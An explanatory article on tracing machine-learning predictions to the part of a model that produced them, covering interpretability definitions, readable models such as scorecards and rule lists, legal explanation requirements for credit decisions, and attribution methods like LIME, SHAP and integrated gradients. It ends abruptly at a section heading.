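# Whether a machine-learning model's prediction can be traced to the part of its logic that produced it

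## What it means to explain a prediction, and what makes a model a black box

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or the opening words of a sentence, into an output, such as a score, a label or the next word. Engineers call the output a prediction, even when it isn't about the future. Lenders, hospitals and courts act on these predictions, and the people affected often want to know why the model produced them. The research field that tries to explain predictions is called explainable AI or interpretability. It dates to at least the early 1990s, and its researchers still disagree about what counts as an explanation.

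Models are usually judged by their accuracy on test examples. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that people demand explanations because this measure leaves out things they care about. An employer who screens applicants with a model, for example, wants productive hires but also lawful and ethical decisions. People ask to see the model's reasoning because typically nobody can write legality and ethics into the score that training tries to raise.

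### A formula that training fills in

A trained model is a fixed formula. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ (theta) stands for the parameters, the formula's adjustable numbers. Newton's law of gravitation has the same form, with a single constant that physicists had to measure. On this account, a machine-learning model differs from a classical scientific one only in size, but a large language model has billions of parameters, and most of the difficulty in explaining its predictions comes from that size.

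Explaining a prediction also depends on where the model's numbers come from. Suppose a bank wants to refuse risky loans. A programmer could write a rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income. Whoever chose "half" can defend the choice. Or the bank could specify only the form of the rule, such as a weighted sum of income, debts and length of credit history, and let a training procedure set the weights. The procedure starts with arbitrary weights, compares the outputs with what past borrowers did, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Nobody picks the final weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

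Explaining the output of hand-written rules is mostly a matter of recording which rules were used. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis, and people could understand the list because people had written the rules. A learned model can also list every multiplication it carried out, but that list is nearly useless as an explanation because nobody chose the individual multiplications for a reason.

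Researchers can have complete data about a neural network and still not know how it reaches a prediction. Anyone who has the weights can read them exactly, repeat any experiment with identical results, and change any number at any point in the computation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. They explain what is missing using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the physical implementation. Engineers know a network's implementation completely, since it consists of matrix multiplications on familiar hardware, but they don't know its algorithm. Nobody wrote the algorithm, so researchers have to infer it by experiment, much as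 they would with a natural system.

An explanation in this sense answers a "why" question. It has to be shorter than the full record of the arithmetic and identify regularities that a person could use to work out further cases. It is a conjecture that trained networks contain algorithms people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the principle of explanatory optimism, and they accept that without it the attempt to reverse-engineer networks is hopeless.

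### Inside a neural network

A neuron, the smallest part of a neural network, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1 and −0.5, the total is 0.5, which the neuron passes on unchanged. If the second weight were −1, the total would be −1 and the neuron would pass on 0. The number that a part of the network computes for a given input is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

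A transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and that list then serves as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer has two components that read the sum and add to it. Attention moves information between positions in the text: for each position it scores the positions it can draw on for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends information from those positions in those proportions. The other component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, as Barez and colleagues do, the list at the end is a plain sum:

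final list = starting list + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + …

From the final list at the last position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

Having a separate term for each component should help trace a word to the part that produced it, but the terms are not independent. The second MLP computed its contribution from a sum that already contained everything before it, so part of a late term's contribution is due to earlier ones. The terms also have no labels for what they represent. Single neurons are a poor source of labels because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are concepts that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations (a particular pattern of values across many neurons). The evidence that Barez and colleagues review supports such directions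 for some concepts and counts against them for others.

### Secret models and complicated ones

The phrase "black box" spread from wartime radar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where amplifiers and filters sat in black-speckled cases, and it came to mean any system that people study only through its inputs and outputs. People can observe the inputs and outputs of a black-box model but cannot follow its computation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two reasons for this. The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret.

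Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. She cites evidence that its formula is simple, but outsiders cannot inspect it and may not even be able to run it on cases they choose. When a complicated model is public, they at least know its input variables and form, and can start analysing its parts. An owner who wants to keep a formula secret also has a motive to make it longer and more complex, since rivals could easily reverse-engineer a very short one.

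Publishing COMPAS would settle most questions about how it reaches a score, but a large language model would remain a black box after its weights were published because it is so complicated. Gambhir and colleagues place common language models among those that nobody can interpret or explain, because users have no access to them. That is true of commercial models, but their complexity is a bigger obstacle than the lack of access. Some developers release their weights, and researchers who download them still face the problem that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe.

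A model's complexity is an imperfect guide to its opacity. A short formula is opaque in one sense if nobody can identify its variables, and a very long list of rules can still be clear about a single case. Opacity also depends largely on who is examining the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes between the developer who cannot follow the computation, the scientist who cannot tell which scientific ideas, if any, underlie it, and the ordinary user who has no common-sense picture of it.

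### Competing meanings of "interpretable"

Lipton reviewed papers that called their models interpretable and found that the word had different meanings. In some papers it meant transparency, an understanding of how the model works. In others it meant post-hoc explanation, an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after training. Such an account may be useful without revealing the mechanism. Lipton divided transparency into three senses that researchers still use.

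A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. Whether a model qualifies depends on its size, whatever its family, which is why Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature. A deep decision tree, which is a long branching series of yes-or-no tests, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The definition is also ambiguous for trees, because a tree may have too many branches for a person to survey, even thousands, while any one case passes through only a dozen and is easy to follow.

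*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that someone can put into words, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Anonymised or heavily processed inputs don't meet this requirement. Parameters that meet it can still mislead. For example, the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also receives variables that indicate old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

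*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, we can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks. He added that humans have none of the three properties.

A widely used review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), later arranged these senses as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, this does not always hold. A three-term formula over anonymised variables is simulatable because a person can work it out by hand, but it is not decomposable because the person can't tell what the variables stand for.

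Rudin distinguishes interpretable models from black boxes that are explained by a second model, built afterwards to imitate the first. She thinks high-stakes decisions should not rest on black boxes explained this way. The designer of an interpretable model constrains its form so that people can read it, for example by using only a few terms or by guaranteeing that the output never falls as a given variable rises. Such a model is its own explanation. Rudin does not offer a general definition of interpretability and doubts that there can be one, because what makes a model readable varies from field to field.

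More recent definitions still differ. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability is a grasp of the model's structure, and explainability is the ability to connect that structure with existing knowledge in the relevant science. Because making that connection requires grasping the structure first, they conclude that models that are explainable but not interpretable do not, in general, exist. In Rudin's terms, however, an explained black box is such a model. *GFGE* (2026) defines both terms relative to an audience. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account. Ten years after Lipton's paper, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined, but sorts its models by his three criteria. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* complains that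 loose terms let some defenders of the field change their position when critics press them.

Lipton advised defining interpretability each time one makes a claim about it. Rudin's distinction is the most practical for tracing predictions because it depends largely on whether anyone needs a second model to understand the first. An interpretable model is then one whose own computation a person can read, and any other model needs a post-hoc explanation or remains unexplained.

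### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation can be global, covering how the model behaves in general, or local, covering why it gave a particular output for one input. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) classifies Lipton's simulatability and decomposability as global. Simulatability means understanding the whole model at once, and decomposability means understanding it part by part.

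Rudin gives a case in which a local explanation is much easier than a global one. A lender's model refuses a loan if the applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad past trade, *or* at least four bad past trades, *or* a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. The list could run to hundreds of such clauses, but a refused applicant would need to see only one that she met, because that clause is an exact and sufficient reason for the refusal. Local explanations of neural networks are rarely as reliable. Lipton warned that a saliency map, which marks the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive, may look very different after a change to a single pixel.

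Two questions for a model's designers underlie all these distinctions. The first is whether they can say in advance what the model will output, including for kinds of input that nobody has tried. They must be able to do this without running the model, since anyone with the weights can run it. The second is whether they can say afterwards which part of the model's logic produced a given output, where a part is a rule, term, component or step that one can name and change separately.

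The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. Suppose one lender uses a rule list like Rudin's, with 2,000 clauses that a training procedure selected. Its staff cannot predict whether the next applicant will get a loan, because nobody can remember 2,000 clauses, but after a refusal the program can print the clause that the applicant met. A second lender uses a neural network, and its staff have noticed that in 50,000 applications it refused everyone with an income below $30,000 and accepted everyone else. They can predict the next answer with near certainty, but they do not know which part of the network produces it. A few neurons may compare income with $30,000, or thousands may share the comparison, or the network may ignore income and use some mixture of postcode and employer that has so far tracked it.

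That last possibility is a problem for the second lender. Claude Shannon showed that indefinitely many internal arrangements of an electrical network can produce the same external behaviour. Barez and colleagues make the same point about machine-learning models. Two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut that fails when conditions change. If the employers in the area raise their wages, the staff's forecasts may start to fail, and the staff could not have foreseen this from their 50,000 cases.

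### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation of a prediction can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the computation that produced the output, or by its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers keep confusing the two. A program trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce convincing ones, but nothing in that training ties them to the model it is supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, such as one that accompanies a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and that a judge takes for the model's actual reasoning.

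An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. A system could claim to highlight the words that mattered to a model, but actually highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every highlight is false. Asking people to rate explanations does not test faithfulness either, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one.

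Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. The first is that two models that always give the same outputs use the same reasoning, so a method that explains them differently is at fault. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs involve similar reasoning. The third is that parts of the input contribute independently to the output, which is the basis for the common check of deleting the supposedly important words to see whether the output changes. All three are doubtful. The lender's network, which might or might not be using income, is a counterexample to the first, and Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse the third.

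Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. The second lender would need an explanatorily faithful explanation to learn what its network is doing.

A readable design does not guarantee that an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Researchers treated attention as a built-in explanation because it assigns a visible weight to every word, until later experiments cast doubt on whether those weights reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that models described as inherently interpretable should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. They also expect almost every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simpler than the model inevitably discards information.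 They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and reporting where it holds. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable in one region of inputs but not in another.

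## Models whose logic can be read directly

With some models, a person can identify exactly which part produced a prediction and check the answer with a calculator. The simplest are linear models, which multiply each input variable by a weight and add up the results. In logistic regression, a version that lenders have long used, the total is the log-odds of an event, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and higher log-odds mean a higher probability.

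### An exact split

Suppose a bank has trained this model:

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.8 × missed payments + 1.5 × debt ratio − 0.1 × years employed

An applicant has missed three payments, owes 0.6 of her annual income and has worked for four years. Her log-odds of default are −2 + 2.4 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.9, a probability of about 71%, so the bank refuses the loan. To explain the refusal, its staff compare her with a reference applicant who has missed one payment, owes 0.4 of his annual income and has worked for six years. His log-odds are −1.2, a probability of about 23%.

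The two log-odds differ by 2.1. Missed payments account for 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6 of the difference, the debt ratio for 1.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.3, and employment for −0.1 × (4 − 6) = 0.2. These add up to the whole difference, and each comes from one term that the staff can name and change separately. The staff can also tell in advance from the formula that one more missed payment will raise any applicant's log-odds by 0.8.

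A scorecard is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, so people can add up the score in their heads. Rudin gives a five-item scorecard for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests, for example, and subtracts one for release at 40 or older. Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks from 11.9% to 95.3%, and each point adds 1 to the log-odds. An algorithm chose the items and points by searching whole-number weights between −10 and 10.

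Rule lists and decision trees don't add anything up. They send each case down a path of yes-or-no tests, and the path is the explanation. Rudin's example is a list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida court data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20; failing that, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; failing that, for anyone with more than three. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

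share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. For a 35-year-old with five prior offences, the third rule produced the prediction. For a 35-year-old with one, no rule did, and the full reason is that all three failed to apply. The rules in such a list also depend on their order. The last rule in a list of 200 applies only to people who have escaped the other 199.

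Generalised additive models keep the sum but replace the weights with curves. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, write them as

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

where each g is a smooth function of one input variable. The bank's curve for missed payments might be almost flat from zero to one and climb steeply after that. To find the share that missed payments contribute to a gap, its staff would subtract the height of the curve at 1 from its height at 3. Explainable boosting machines, or EBMs, are a popular modern version. They build up the curves through many small corrections, taking the variables in turn, and often add terms for pairs of variables.

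### Where the split stops being exact

The bank's explanation depends on whom it picks as the reference. Take instead an applicant with two missed payments, a debt ratio of 0.2 and 14 years in work, whose log-odds are −1.5. The order of the reasons changes:

| Input variable | Share of the gap, reference (1, 0.4, 6) | Share of the gap, reference (2, 0.2, 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.6 | 0.8 |
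| Debt ratio | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Years employed | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Both columns are correct, since they compare the applicant with different people. The formula doesn't determine which comparison to use, so the bank has to choose one.

The split is also exact only in log-odds, whereas most people think in probabilities. If the staff start from the original reference applicant, raising the debt ratio from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 5.8 percentage points to the probability of default when they make that change first, and about 7 points when they raise the number of missed payments first. The curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is steeper near 50%, so the same change in log-odds changes the probability more there.

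Interactions between variables cause this problem even in log-odds. Suppose the bank's model had a further term, 1 × missed payments × debt ratio. Between the reference applicant and the refused one, this term rises by 1.4, from 0.4 to 1.8. If the missed payments change first, they are credited with 0.8 of the increase and the debt ratio with 0.6. If the debt ratio changes first, it is credited with 0.2 and the missed payments with 1.2. Shapley values, a widely used way of scoring inputs, average over all such orders, but that averaging is a convention that does not come from the model. The bank could avoid dividing the increase by reporting the two variables together as one reason.

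Correlated variables make the weights arbitrary. If the bank sends a reminder letter after almost every missed payment and the model is also given the number of letters, training could put the weight of 0.8 on the payments, put it on the letters, or split it between them. Nearly every applicant would get the same score in each case. The terms of any of these formulas correctly show how it reached a score, but they are a poor guide to what makes people default.

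Size also limits how well people can read a model. Rudin cites psychological research that people can handle about seven items at once, and readable models often exceed that. An additive model with 30 variables has 30 curves, and those variables form 435 possible pairs. The model used in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) gives every pair its own terms. Even a single term can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the pair terms EBMs learn are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike instead forces each pair term into a simple bell shape, and on six datasets this came close to the accuracy of unrestricted terms. Boosted trees, such as those built by XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, add up hundreds or thousands of small trees, and nobody can follow the sum even though a person could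 read any one tree.

### Rudin's case and the replies

Rudin accepts that readable models take more work to build but argues that high-stakes decisions justify it. Every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched it perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while using different variables. ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history.

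Her other arguments are practical. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half the forms will contain an error. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Some judges may not know this, but they could see such an omission in a readable model. The three-rule CORELS list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Readable models did just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

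Reading a model can help improve its accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms came within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data, then correcting them. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that use a black box to report how accurate a readable model would have been.

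Rudin uses what she calls the Rashomon set to explain why an accurate, readable model should exist. The set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. A finite dataset can rarely identify a single best model, so the set may be large, and she conjectures that a large and varied set is likely to contain a simple model. Her evidence is that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. The argument is weaker where data are plentiful and the pattern is intricate, since few simple models will then come close to the best.

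Large Rashomon sets also weaken the reasons a readable model provides. If fifty formulas fit the bank's records equally well, the bank may refuse an applicant for missed payments under one, refuse her because of her employment under another, and accept her under a third. Each formula is a faithful explanation of its own output, but the reason the applicant receives depends on which formula the bank happened to adopt. Rudin acknowledges that a small change in the data may produce a completely different model, but she sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

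*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) replies directly to Rudin. It turns explanations of a black box into predictors and measures how much accuracy they lose. The AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.917 for the black box and 0.900 for an additive model. The paper concludes that one can keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what the additive model would have shown, although correlated inputs make the explanations somewhat worse. This is good evidence that explanations can predict a black box's outputs, but it doesn't answer the ProPublica objection, which is about which variables the black box uses to produce them.

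Others doubt that readable models are always easier to understand. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Andrew Bell and colleagues that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that interpretable models are not inherently more explainable. That fits Koike's complaint about EBMs.

### What readability costs on tables of data

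Doohan and her co-authors reviewed 143 papers that compared additive models with ordinary neural networks on 430 datasets, and found that neither consistently did better on the most common measures. Networks tended to do better with more data and more variables, but their lead narrowed over the years. The search for papers ended in November 2024, and competing models have since become much stronger.

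TabArena, a public benchmark, ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. As *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points means an expected win in 91% of comparisons, and an untuned random forest (an average of many decision trees) sits at 1,000 by definition. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the ranking of 99 methods on 51 datasets. These are four of the entries, with the tuned versions of the last three:

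| Method | Readable? | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,389 | 16.9% |
| EBM | Yes, up to a point | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Linear model | Yes | 949 | 34.6% |

These ratings imply that CatBoost should beat an EBM on about 73% of datasets and that Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 99%. The last column shows that the margins are smaller than those percentages suggest, at least between CatBoost and the EBM. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, tuned CatBoost led the tuned EBM by 239 points. The lead is now 168, so readable models have not fallen further behind boosted trees. The new accuracy gap is with networks that developers pretrain on many other tables, often synthetic ones, and that then predict from a new table's labelled rows without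 further training. Rudin's claim that accuracy and readability rarely conflict was reasonable for the models of 2018. Readable models are usually less accurate than the best models of 2026, and a designer has to ask whether the difference matters for the decision being made.

Average accuracy may be the wrong test, since models often meet cases unlike those they trained on. Dimitriadis and colleagues ran their additive model on 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. They then removed regions from 40 datasets, trained on the rest and tested on the removed regions. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM did, because its smooth curves extend more sensibly into gaps in the data. But this model also has terms for every pair of features, which make it harder to read, so not all of that robustness may be available in an easily readable model.

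No single readable model is best for every task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, performed best at predicting numbers, but no stable ranking emerged for sorting cases into two classes. Methods that search hard for the smallest model took much longer to train.

A designer can make a model readable and lose performance on only part of the problem. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating donated kidneys that settles 93.5% of cases by readable rules and defers the rest. Its decisions were 9.1% worse on average than those of XGBoost, on a measure that counts the harm of wrong decisions. Most of the gap came from kidneys for which the rules gave less certain results, and there was essentially no gap where certainty was high.

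Another compromise is to make only the last step readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies a pretrained network so that each prediction is a weighted average of the known outcomes of past cases. Accuracy on 55 datasets stayed within 0.2% of the original network's. A refused loan applicant could learn which earlier borrowers counted most against her, but not why the network scored them as similar to her.

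### Why images and language are different

These results depend on each column having a clear meaning. People can argue about the weight on missed payments, but the brightness of one pixel has no fixed meaning, because the same spot is fur in one photograph and grass in the next. Only combinations of many pixels show a dog. Similarly, an additive model that scores film reviews word by word has to give "bad" the same weight in "bad" and "not bad". Adding a term for the pair would fix that example but not the many longer ones. Image and text data are plentiful and dominated by interactions among many variables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by such interactions, and that deep networks generally do best where data are plentiful.

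Rudin agrees that using fewer pixels would not make an image classifier readable. She points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow, and decide by a weighted sum of the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on. The sum is part of the model's computation and can be split as exactly as the bank's formula, but a large network still calculates the similarities, and nobody can read that part. Concept bottleneck models, which make a network decide using concepts that people have named, have the same limit. Nobody has built a fully readable general-purpose language model that is about as capable as the existing ones.

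### What the law counts as enough

Lawmakers and courts have had to decide how much explanation is enough before researchers agreed on what an explanation is. In the United States, Regulation B entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons, and telling them that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A lender that uses a scorecard can meet this requirement easily, but one that uses a black box has to rely on a post-hoc method.

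The American standard does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. To select the reasons, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Because regulators accept either average, two lenders with the same formula could lawfully send the same person different reasons.

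European law requires more explanation of how the data were used. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that such a person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it would not be a concise and intelligible explanation.

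The Court suggested that a company could show how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could tell its applicant that with one missed payment instead of three, her probability of default would have been 33% instead of 71%. Rudin thinks such statements are generally inadequate for black boxes in high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse the outcome may differ from person to person. The Court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The ruling binds other national courts that face the same issue, though in May 2026 a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still pending, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

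Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the system's output even when a person makes the final decision. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, as the industry federation Leaseurope notes.

Refused borrowers may be unable to rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* does not list Article 86 among the provisions that an amending law postponed that summer. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the same law delayed until December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk.

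## Scoring the inputs behind a prediction

A lender has to give refused applicants its reasons even if nobody can interpret its model. One way to find those reasons is attribution, which divides responsibility for a prediction among the input variables. Each variable gets a score, which is positive if the variable raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, which date from 2016 and 2017 and differ in how they define a variable's share.

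### LIME: a simple model around one input

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It imitates the black box near one input, using a model simple enough to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain the prediction for a piece of text in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the text, deleting a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
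3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the words present, using no more than a set number of words.

The weights of the linear model are the scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the copies z, f is the black box, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of a copy at distance D from the original. The user chooses σ (sigma), which sets how far "near" extends. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

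Ribeiro and his co-authors used LIME to show that a classifier was bad despite its 94% accuracy on new examples. The classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, but LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would not help it classify text from other sources.

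LIME gives little guarantee that its explanation is accurate. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will match it there, though the user can measure the mismatch on the copies. The choice of what to delete also limits what LIME can find. If a model calls photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, greying out patches will not reveal that reason.

### SHAP: an average over every order

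Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a model, start with all the input variables unknown and reveal them one at a time. Credit each variable with the change in the output when it joins the known ones. That change depends on which variables came earlier, so the method averages it over every possible order. For a variable i among M variables, the result is

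φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of variables other than i, |S| is the number of variables in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the variables in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They proved that only one way of splitting a prediction into a sum of scores has all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value. A missing variable gets a score of zero. If a model changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall. LIME's weights generally lack the first or third property.

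The theorem doesn't specify what the model outputs when a variable is "unknown". Most models can't run with gaps in their input, so the user has to fill them. One option is to use values from a single baseline, such as a typical applicant. Another is to average over values from the training data, drawn without regard to the known variables. A third is to average only over values that are realistic given the known ones.

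These options can produce very different scores. Suppose the bank sends a reminder letter after every missed payment, and its model uses the payments but ignores the letters. If the bank fills the gaps independently, the letters score zero, but it has to run the model on impossible customers who missed three payments and received no letters. If it allows only realistic values, the letters get half the credit because they reveal the missed payments, even though the model ignores them.

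Computing exact Shapley values also requires the model's output for every set of variables, or about a million sets for 20 variables. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of these sets by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but with weights set by the Shapley formula.

### Integrated gradients: the slope along a path

A neural network offers a shortcut, because the procedure that trains it can also calculate the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input variable. The gradient alone is a poor measure of contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

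Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope along the line, and α (alpha) is the position along that line. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

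The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. A variable that never affects the output gets a score of zero. Sundararajan and his co-authors also required *implementation invariance*, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same scores, even if they work differently inside.

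They argued that only integrated gradients satisfies these and similar rules, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four alternative sets of rules, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies. Shapley values are also the only method that satisfies a certain set of rules, so this kind of uniqueness isn't enough to choose between the two methods. For example, they divide credit differently for the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values give each variable half. Sundararajan and his co-authors admit that preferring either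 answer is somewhat subjective.

For a linear model, both methods reproduce the exact split described earlier for the bank's formula, as long as the baseline is the bank's reference applicant.

### Two rules with the same scores

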